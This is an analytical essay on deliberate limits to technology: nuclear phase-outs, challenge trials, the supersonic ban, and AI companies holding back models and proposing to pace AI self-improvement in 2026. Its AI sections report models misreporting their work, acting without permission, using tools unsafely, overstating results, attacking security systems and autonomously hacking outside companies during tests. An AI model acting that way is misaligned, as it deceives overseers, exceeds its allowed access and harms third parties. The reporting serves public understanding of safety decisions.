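Comparisons with Asia have not settled the matter. Reactors in South Korea and China cost $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt of capacity, while Western ones cost more than $8,000. According to McMahon's *3 Reasons Nuclear Power Plants Are More Expensive in the West*, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology blamed the gap mainly on project design and construction management. The Cato Institute's *Would a Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy?* concludes that at recent Western prices, new reactors could not compete even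 if the price of fossil fuels included the cost of their environmental damage.

The industry was already in trouble before Three Mile Island. About 40% of reactor cancellations came before the accident, partly because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than planners had expected. Even so, Poberejsky and Gex estimate that without the accident the United States would have 200 more reactors and would have avoided 2.3 million early deaths by 2020. Their estimate is best read as an upper limit. In their calculation, reactors are about three times as powerful as real ones and supply 94% of American electricity, while France, which kept building reactors, gets about 70% of its electricity from them.

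So policy alone explains why Germany closed its reactors and largely explains why Italy went without them, but it explains only an unknown part of the American halt. Some of the American rules were also reasonable. Reactor designers had not considered earthquakes at all until the proposal to build at Bodega Bay, close to the San Andreas fault.

### Lives and money

AI Impacts uses estimates from the website Our World in Data of how many deaths each energy source causes per terawatt-hour, roughly the electricity that 100,000 American homes use in a year. Coal causes about 25 deaths, mostly through air pollution, and natural gas about 3. Nuclear power causes 0.03, even counting its accidents, and most of those deaths came from the evacuation around Fukushima.

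AI Impacts then supposes that the United States had switched a fifth of its electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year, to nuclear power. About 20,000 fewer people would die each year if the reactors had replaced coal plants, and about 2,000 fewer if they had replaced gas plants. Replacing coal would also save $16 billion a year in generating costs and avoid about $30 billion of climate damage. Replacing gas would save almost nothing on generation but avoid about $20 billion of climate damage.

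The dollar figures assume that American reactors could produce electricity for $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal, which would require construction costs close to South Korea's. They therefore include the cost of bad management as well as the cost of the limit.

The German estimate has a better foundation, because the closures were sudden and their cause was political. The final version of *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, uses a machine-learning model trained on hourly data from power plants. It compares how much the model predicted each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open with what happened. Coal plants and imports filled most of the gap. The closures cost society €3 to €8 billion a year, mainly because air pollution killed more people. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, adds that the result holds even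 after allowing for faster investment in renewable energy.

The working paper had put the cost higher, at $12 billion a year. It is also the source of the widely repeated figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year, which the Washington Examiner reported in *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* and AI Impacts used.

Even the lower range is hard to justify by the risk of an accident. Suppose the closed reactors together had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a major accident each year. Closing them would be worth even the lowest estimate only if an accident would cost at least €3 trillion, about as much as Germany's economy produced in a year.

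### Vaccine trials that infect volunteers

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who falls ill. In a challenge trial, they deliberately expose volunteers to the disease, so they need far fewer people and can finish in about two months. About 38,000 people offered to take part in such trials for covid, but researchers ran only one, after regulators had approved several vaccines.

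In a companion study, AI Impacts estimated what faster challenge trials could have saved in the United States. It calculated the deaths in two ways, by spreading all the pandemic's deaths evenly over 25 months and by comparing the year before vaccines became common with the year after.

| Time saved | Money | Deaths avoided, spread evenly | Deaths avoided, comparing years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | $0.8–1.8 trillion | 90,000–110,000 | 20,000 |
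| Six months | $2.4–5.3 trillion | 260,000–340,000 | 60,000 |

To estimate worldwide totals, AI Impacts multiplies the monetary figure by four and the number of deaths by six. Its overview, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, gives only orders of magnitude, which is about as much precision as the estimates can support.

Saving two months would have required researchers to finish their preparations by July 2020. AI Impacts itself says that preparing a challenge trial takes at least eight months. Eight months from March 2020 is November, when Pfizer published the results of its ordinary trial. The six-month estimate assumes that researchers could skip the preparations by exposing volunteers to people who are already sick, and AI Impacts calls that estimate very speculative. Even with earlier results, factories might not have been able to supply the vaccine any sooner.

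Some doctors saw little need for challenge trials. In Gavi's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19*, the infectious disease specialist Kirsten Lyke says that ordinary trials with 30,000 to 40,000 people per vaccine were possible because covid was so common. For covid, then, the real saving may have been close to zero, but it could be much larger in a future epidemic if researchers prepare in advance.

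### Why mistaken limits last

Korzekwa's review of these cases, since retitled *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, points out that the public blames regulators for approving something that goes wrong, but gives them little credit for approvals that go well and rarely notices refusals that lead to deaths. The same is true of committees that review medical trials. The nuclear evidence fits this explanation, although AI Impacts is unsure whether the American rules grew for this reason or because activists set out to make reactors too expensive.

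Accidents help to keep such limits in place because everyone can see a meltdown, while nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal plant. In 2015, 81% of Germans supported the nuclear closures. Korzekwa also stresses social norms. A company that built a reactor in defiance of the rules would ruin its reputation as well as break the law. These norms vary by country, which is why Italy and France could make opposite choices.

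Losing construction experience also helps keep a limit in place. One contractor on two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia was unprepared for nuclear work, and the resulting delays made nuclear power look like an even worse investment.

### Was the loss bearable?

Defenders of limits can point out that the world still has nuclear power. France kept its reactors, and China and India are building many more. The countries that stopped also did well enough without it. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* imagines telling someone in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023. That person might have expected a war or an economic collapse, but other industries kept growing. The essay uses this example against the claim that a long pause in AI would end in stagnation or a global police state.

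*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* also argues that American rules slowed nuclear research everywhere, since countries building reactors today still use types developed before 1970. If so, one leading country can slow a whole field. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to limit AI, but it also means that the country's mistakes harm the whole world. One reader objected that AI would be harder to limit, because a developer can train and sell a model within a year, while a reactor takes much longer to pay off.

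The limits are now partly reversing, and AI is one reason. *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power* (Jamison, 2026) describes technology companies turning to nuclear power because their data centres need so much electricity. C3 News Magazine reports that the owner of the Three Mile Island plant will reopen it and sell all its electricity to Microsoft, and that Amazon is investing in small reactors in Virginia and Washington state.

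Critics think the reversal is too hasty. The AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* says that nuclear projects often take ten to twenty years, too long to keep up with AI, and that the government is creating safety problems by rushing them. The delay also shows that reversing a limit is slow, and the reversal can't help the people whom air pollution killed in the meantime.

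The deaths caused by limiting a technology that could end civilisation have to be weighed against the reduction in that risk. If the highest of AI Impacts' yearly figures, 20,000 American deaths, continued for 45 years, the total would be 900,000. That is terrible, but it is about 0.01% of the people alive today. A limit on AI that caused as many deaths would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.01 percentage points. However, delaying advanced AI could do far more harm than delaying nuclear power, because its benefits could be far greater.

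By 2011 Germany had decades of operating records from which to estimate the danger of nuclear power. Nobody has such records for superintelligence, so regulators could not correct exaggerated fear or complacency in the same way. This difference weakens the sceptics' reply that many people also thought nuclear power was uniquely dangerous and were mostly wrong.

### Supersonic flight: banning speed to prevent noise

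An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that merge as they travel, and people below hear a boom like thunder. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound over the United States without special permission. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that the agency wanted to protect people from the booms. It used speed as a stand-in for noise because researchers could not say how loud a boom was acceptable, and the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was poor.

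The rule was sensible at first, because speed is easy to measure and fast aircraft usually did make booms. Engineers later found ways to fly faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground, but the rule banned those flights too. The FAA gave special permission only for research and testing in isolated areas. Manufacturers had little reason to build a quiet supersonic airliner, because no one could have sold tickets for supersonic flights across the country.

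In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to take steps to repeal the ban within 180 days, according to DLA Piper (2026), a law firm. On 30 June 2026 the agency proposed a replacement that would let aircraft fly faster than sound over land if the boom raised air pressure on the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, about 1/20,000 of normal air pressure. Operators could prove this by measurement or modelling.

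Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) reports that the proposal was open for comment until 17 August and that Congress was considering its own bill. Beveridge & Diamond's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) reports that environmental and noise campaigners have signalled that they will oppose the change. The FAA still has to write rules for take-off and landing noise.

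The ban's cost is hard to estimate. The FAA estimates only the savings in paperwork, about $2.4 million, and not the value of faster travel. The ban was probably not the only obstacle to supersonic travel, since only two airlines bought Concorde even though it could fly at full speed over the Atlantic.

A stand-in can also be too lenient. The 1972 Interim Agreement limited the number of missile launchers, so both sides put more warheads on each missile. A limit on the computing power used to train AI could fail in the same way if developers learned to build dangerous models with less of it. Some nuclear rules are too strict because they use paperwork as a stand-in for safety. Nuclear plants use the same reinforcing steel as ordinary buildings, but theirs costs more because of the extra testing and documents.

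When regulators can't measure a harm directly, they often have to use a proxy for it. They then need to check regularly whether the proxy still tracks the harm. Members of the ozone treaty revised their limits after three years, while the FAA took 53 years to propose a limit on the sonic boom itself.

### Net benefit and the other tests

Germany's closures fail the test of net benefit unless the economists have badly underestimated the danger of an accident. The American limit on nuclear power probably fails too, but less clearly, because some of the rules made reactors safer and new plants might have been too expensive anyway. The supersonic ban probably met the test in 1973 but no longer did once quiet flight became practical.

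Both technologies pass the test of ability, since companies had already built reactors and supersonic aircraft. Both limits were also durable. Italy has gone more than 35 years without nuclear power, and the supersonic ban has lasted even longer. The German, Italian and supersonic limits were deliberate choices, while the American halt in reactor building was only partly one. Nuclear power does worst on the test of temptation, because coal and gas could supply the same electricity and an electricity company could not charge people for cleaner air.

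The German government mistakenly treated closing a reactor as simply removing a danger, when a coal plant often replaced it. Anyone judging a limit on AI should likewise ask what people would do instead. The limit may add little new danger if they would use weaker AI that is already in use, but it could make the danger worse if developers would move to a country with no safety rules.

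## AI companies that held back a model on their own

The limits on reactors and supersonic flight applied to every company in a country. An AI company that holds back a model on its own has no protection from rivals that continue. Several companies held back models in 2026 anyway, while one withdrew a promise to do so.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes between "burning a lead" and "dropping out of the race". A company that holds back a model is burning a lead if it spends its head start on safety work without falling behind anyone, and dropping out of the race if it slows down or stops even though others will overtake it.

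A company can hold back a model and use its lead for safety research without anyone's agreement, but only for as long as it is ahead. Suppose it is three months ahead and safety research removes half of the remaining risk each year, one of the rates in Bostrom's model. Three months of research then cuts a 20% chance of disaster to about 17%. If research removes 90% of the remaining risk each year, the chance falls to about 11%. After three months, rivals catch up with their own systems, which may not have been developed with the same care. Carlsmith adds that if everyone races to gain a lead they can use for safety research, nobody may have much of one.

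A company can drop out of the race indefinitely, but whoever is still racing remains a danger. Carlsmith lists reasons a company might drop out anyway. It may think the risks of continuing are too high, refuse to destroy humanity even if someone else will, or hope to reduce the pressure on others a little. It could also put more of its resources into safety research and give the results away. None of the companies below dropped out.

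### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex because of safety concerns. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) broke the news in the Wall Street Journal on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help.

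Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

Four weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had described GPT-6 Astra as the company's most aligned model so far. One test gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Good results for one model are evidently weak evidence that the next will do as well.

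Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra delayed OpenAI only briefly. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), 50 days after the cancellation and between two and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra would have appeared. OpenAI also had plenty of other products to sell. It had launched three models in September (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), and it released two smaller GPT-6.1 models during the wait.

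Rivals kept releasing models in the meantime. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. That month, the research group Epoch AI reported that Fable 5.2 had taken the record from GPT-6 Astra on its index, which combines many benchmarks. Eight days after Fable 5.2's release, GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it, so OpenAI was behind on that index for about a week.

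OpenAI then charged 20% less for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra. According to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (Newsroom America, 2026), the company also said the new model beat Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) describes early testers' complaints about unproductive loops and unfinished tasks. OpenAI may have lost some contracts while it waited, but there is no public sign that customers punished it for the delay.

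It is hard to say how much OpenAI gave up by holding back the model, because the dangerous behaviour was also a commercial defect. A business can't hand a long task to an agent that misreports its work. The company had also just had a summer of incidents in which AI systems acted outside their instructions, and another would have been expensive.

OpenAI chose the tests, ran them and decided what counted as a pass. If it had released the model, outsiders would have depended largely on what it published about the results. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that the company had since let in four outside groups to assess its models' alignment and its safeguards. This was too late for anyone to check the September decision.

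OpenAI's decision limited only the model's release. The company had already trained the model, and it turned to improving the safety of later models that it expected to be even more capable. Because a model can also do damage before any customer uses it, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* covers containing models during research and monitoring them when employees use them.

### OpenAI's pause in training

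In July 2026, OpenAI learned that models can be dangerous before they are released. Models it was testing planned and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company, and Fortune (2026) reports that they did so autonomously. OpenAI did more in response than shelve a product.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to isolate its research computers better and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experiments for longer. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". The monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

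OpenAI's short pause was a limit on development, since a model that has not been trained cannot be stolen or misused. The company launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large run for future versions. Astra then held Epoch's record for two months, so any advantage rivals gained from the pause did not last.

Anthropic did not pause. A few days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards were solid enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The headline's wording suggests that OpenAI lost its nerve, which is itself a small penalty for a company preparing to go public. The episode resembles the outcome in which a leader pauses while a follower races, except that neither company was clearly ahead.

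### Hacking ability for selected users

In early August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" hacking ability, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. By September, OpenAI was sure the model had it. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one assessment, it broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer.

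OpenAI released the model to the public within days of its launch but limited its most advanced hacking functions to a group of testers, and planned to widen access for defenders later. Everyone else got a version with more safeguards, which refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would still have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore also monitors accounts and can stop suspicious work partway through.

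Anthropic held its model back for longer. According to an October post on X by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had the first of its Mythos models in February 2026 but let only a small group of partners working on cyber defence use it until June, when it had stronger safeguards. Amodei wrote: "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." He was answering a critic and had reason to stress what Anthropic had given up, but the dates support him. By October, Anthropic said, a Chinese model called GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

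The restriction lasted for about four of the eight months between Anthropic's first Mythos model and a rival model that nearly matched it. Using up a lead this way can work, because the partners could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool, and those fixes remain after the lead is gone. However, limiting customer access does not reduce the risk of an accident inside the company.

Companies have released models in stages since at least 2019. In February of that year OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a plausible page of text, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, worked on the model. OpenAI released larger versions in steps and the full model in November. By then two young computer scientists had published a replica.

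When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it wrote that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". Others had released larger models since August, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of staged release. By then it was treating the limit as practice for later releases. The limit probably prevented little harm, and it had few downsides. The restrictions of 2026 had much better evidence behind them, because GPT-6 Astra had found and used two unknown flaws during a test, whereas OpenAI had only imagined how GPT-2 might be misused.

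### Kimi K3.1 Pro: a little less skill, then open publication

The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training to make it worse at hacking. This reduced its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

The removal therefore cancelled 9.5 points of a 57.5-point improvement, or about a sixth. Moonshot still released a model far better at hacking than its previous one. Much of that skill presumably comes from being good at programming, which no company would remove from a model it hopes to sell to programmers.

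Twelve days later Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with enough hardware can now run the model without Moonshot's supervision, train it further on cyberattack material, and perhaps recover the lost points. Moonshot can't withdraw the weights. Keeping them private would have done much more to restrict dangerous hacking than filtering the training material.

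But if Moonshot was going to publish the weights anyway, filtering was sensible. Users can easily train a published model to stop refusing requests, and nobody monitors what they do with it on their own computers. Missing knowledge is harder to restore, because someone has to collect the material and train the model on it.

Holding back a version of its model does not seem to have hurt Moonshot much. On 3 December its model led the open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Because the released model is public, outsiders can easily check half of the company's claim by measuring how well that model hacks. Only Moonshot can test the version that scored 90.5%.

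### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy under which it would pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, regardless of what its rivals did. The company dropped this promise in February 2026.

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping would not have helped anyone. In Carlsmith's terms, the company gave up its promise to drop out but kept the option of burning a lead, since the new policy still provided for a delay if Anthropic considered itself the leader and thought the risk of catastrophe significant.

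The reasoning is the same as in the payoff table for two rivals, where racing was the better reply to racing. It is a good argument against an unconditional promise to pause, but it doesn't apply to a promise to pause if the other leading companies do too. Amodei has since proposed legislation that would bind all of them. OpenAI's safety framework has similarly allowed it, since April 2025, to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

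On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports the statement's main charge, that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the dropped promise. They counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signatories distrust Anthropic but don't agree on what it should do, since some want AI to go faster and others want it to stop.

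The critics have a good point about Anthropic's promise to pause. Such a commitment has value only when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one as competition intensified. Rivals and governments now have less reason to rely on its future promises.

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. He said no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. The company also said it would wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve the next.

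Anthropic delayed a model after it had dropped its promise to do so. The delay limits development, as OpenAI's pause in August did, and no accident prompted it. But the public learned of it from the chief executive, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, and Anthropic can end it at any time. It is too early to know whether customers will leave or rivals will take advantage of the delay.

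### Does a leader pull others upward?

Amodei defends Anthropic's place at the front with what he calls the "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains that this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to spread them, not building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

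Amodei thinks this strategy works better for a leading company, which can do more to raise other companies' standards. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he described the strategy as a middle way between building too fast, which is reckless, and not building, which deprives people of the benefits or leaves AI to authoritarian powers. He still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

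There is some evidence that one company's caution leads others to follow. Anthropic committed in September to admitting outside evaluators with employee-like access, and OpenAI started its own version in November. OpenAI also limited access to its best hacking functions after Anthropic did the same with Mythos. But both changes could have other causes. The White House had encouraged companies to admit evaluators, and OpenAI had just had the Hugging Face incident.

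Anthropic invented the argument that one company's careful behaviour leads its rivals to be more careful, but August provides a counterexample. OpenAI told Axios on 7 August that it was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. About a week later, Anthropic was still insisting that it did not need to slow down.

A leading company also pushes its rivals to move faster, which Amodei admits and calls a real tension. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is running two races, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence, and drawing its rivals into both. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's safety practices are far from adequate. He also points out that a company can set a good example from second place, and Amodei agrees but thinks the example would have less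 influence.

Bostrom's model gives a sense of how large the benefit of Anthropic's example would have to be. Suppose Anthropic's lead brings superintelligence six months sooner, and safety research would have removed half of the remaining risk each year. Six more months of research would have removed about 29% of the risk, so Anthropic's example would have to cut the risk from the whole industry by at least that much to make up for the lost time. If its lead speeds up the field by only one month, a cut of about 6% would be enough. Nobody has measured either effect, so the argument can't justify leading without other evidence. The more Anthropic's example would still influence other companies from second place, the better second place looks.

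### The five tests

| | Temptation | Ability | Choice | Durability | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause | Strong | Yes | Yes, after an accident | Two weeks, longer for some runs | Probably positive |
| Mythos for partners only | Strong | Yes | Yes | About four months | Probably positive |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Weaker, since the product was faulty | Yes | Partly | Seven weeks, until a better model replaced it | Probably positive |
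| Kimi K3.1 Pro's filtered training | Weak | Yes | Yes | Doubtful once the weights were public | Small |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Strong | Yes | Yes | Dropped in under two and a half years | Unclear |

These limits easily pass the test of ability, because OpenAI and Anthropic already had the models they held back or were about to train the next ones. By contrast, nobody had built a mirror bacterium, and missile defences never worked well. The Mythos case also does well on the test of temptation, since Anthropic could have sold the model for four more months.

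The obvious weakness of the limits that companies put into practice in 2026 is that they were short. Even the biologists' pause of 1974 lasted longer, at seven months, and nobody was getting rich from recombinant DNA at the time. The companies lost little in 2026 partly because their limits were so short. These cases are evidence that a company can give up weeks or a few months of a lead and survive, but we don't know what would happen if it had to fall behind for a year.

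Verification was also poor. In most cases, the main source for what a company had given up was the company itself, which benefited from a good reputation. Outside evaluators may improve verification if they can see training plans as well as finished models and publish their findings without the company's approval.

Holding back a model for a few months gives people time to repair software before attackers get a new tool. But if making superintelligence safe takes years, no company's current lead is long enough, and a careful company would have to drop out of the race or find a way to make its rivals slow down too.

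## The 2026 proposals to slow AI that builds AI

In the second half of 2026, people inside the leading AI companies began asking for rules that would slow their own company and its rivals together. Most of their proposals concentrate on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems. Whether to curb it is the biggest question in the debate over "pacing", as people now call slowing AI on purpose, according to the introduction to Fist's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*

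The proposals single out this capability because every other precaution takes time. Suppose a company needs six months to develop its next generation of models, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. Six generations would then take less than a year instead of three years, and safety researchers would have under a week to study the fifth before the sixth arrived. Nobody has observed such a sequence, but AI seems to have begun speeding up AI research.

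### How much does AI already speed up the research?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its software. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. A test with a fixed goal is more informative. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

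When coding gets faster, AI research as a whole speeds up by less. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up at about 1.6 times for engineering but only 1.15 to 1.2 times for overall progress. The overall figure is lower because engineering is only part of researchers' work, they also need computers to run experiments, and some progress comes from using more computing power and data.

The best-informed estimate is higher. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks and published its findings on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80%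 of the acceleration. If both central estimates are right, Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

The estimate is uncertain. It falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Outsiders also can't check it properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

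There is also evidence on the other side. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so nobody can tell how much they would have invented without that knowledge.

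Human inventions can also cause a burst of progress. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which people had invented. Some researchers suspect that talk of AI improving itself is a sales pitch. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big companies were "jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train", as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

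METR's estimate and Epoch's test are compatible. METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, and it also found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI can speed up research a great deal without inventing much.

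Estimates of the speed-up have also risen quickly. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that Anthropic, six weeks before METR's report, had estimated at least 1.5 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but says they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

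### From a request for tools to a speed limit

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI had revealed a week earlier that its models had attacked two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a hacking test. More than 1,200 people signed the letter at first, including senior executives (Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) later put the number at 1,324 and listed Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

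The signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask anyone to change pace yet, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The Axios headline described the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. The letter is some evidence that it is a stag hunt instead, since senior people at rival companies wanted the option of holding back together. But signing required little of them, and people who want that option may still not want to use it.

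In his September essay, Amodei said it was time to slow down. He had seen little sense in the pause proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn from them, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

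He gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which worried him because he thought that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

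His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would permanently host outside evaluators and give them access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not slow any company's development by itself.

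The November essay moved from agreements between companies to legislation. Amodei proposed five principles, several of which Lifland (2026) quotes at length in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
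- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
- The government would pace the frontier more generally, by blocking models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

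Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also wanted to keep states free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and to keep companies liable for harm even if they complied with the new rules.

### What a wait of 60 to 90 days would do

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the top score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The table shows how much progress would occur during a waiting period at that pace, and at twice that pace, which assumes METR's estimate for Anthropic applies to the whole field.

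| Length of wait | At 14 points a year | At 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's current trial) | 0.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 60 days | 2.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 90 days | 3.5 points | 6.9 points |

Claude Fable 5.2's record score of 174 was five points above GPT-6 Astra's, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. Progress over the length of the proposed wait would equal about half to two thirds of this recent gap between the two leading companies at the older pace, and about the whole gap at the doubled pace.

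A company that waited would lose less than this, because it could still sell the new model and do research with the old one. If the new model would make research 10% faster than the old one does, waiting 75 days to use it would set research back by about a week, or roughly 0.3 points. If the new model would double the speed of research, the same wait would set it back by more than five weeks. So the more a new model would speed up research, the more progress a company would lose by waiting.

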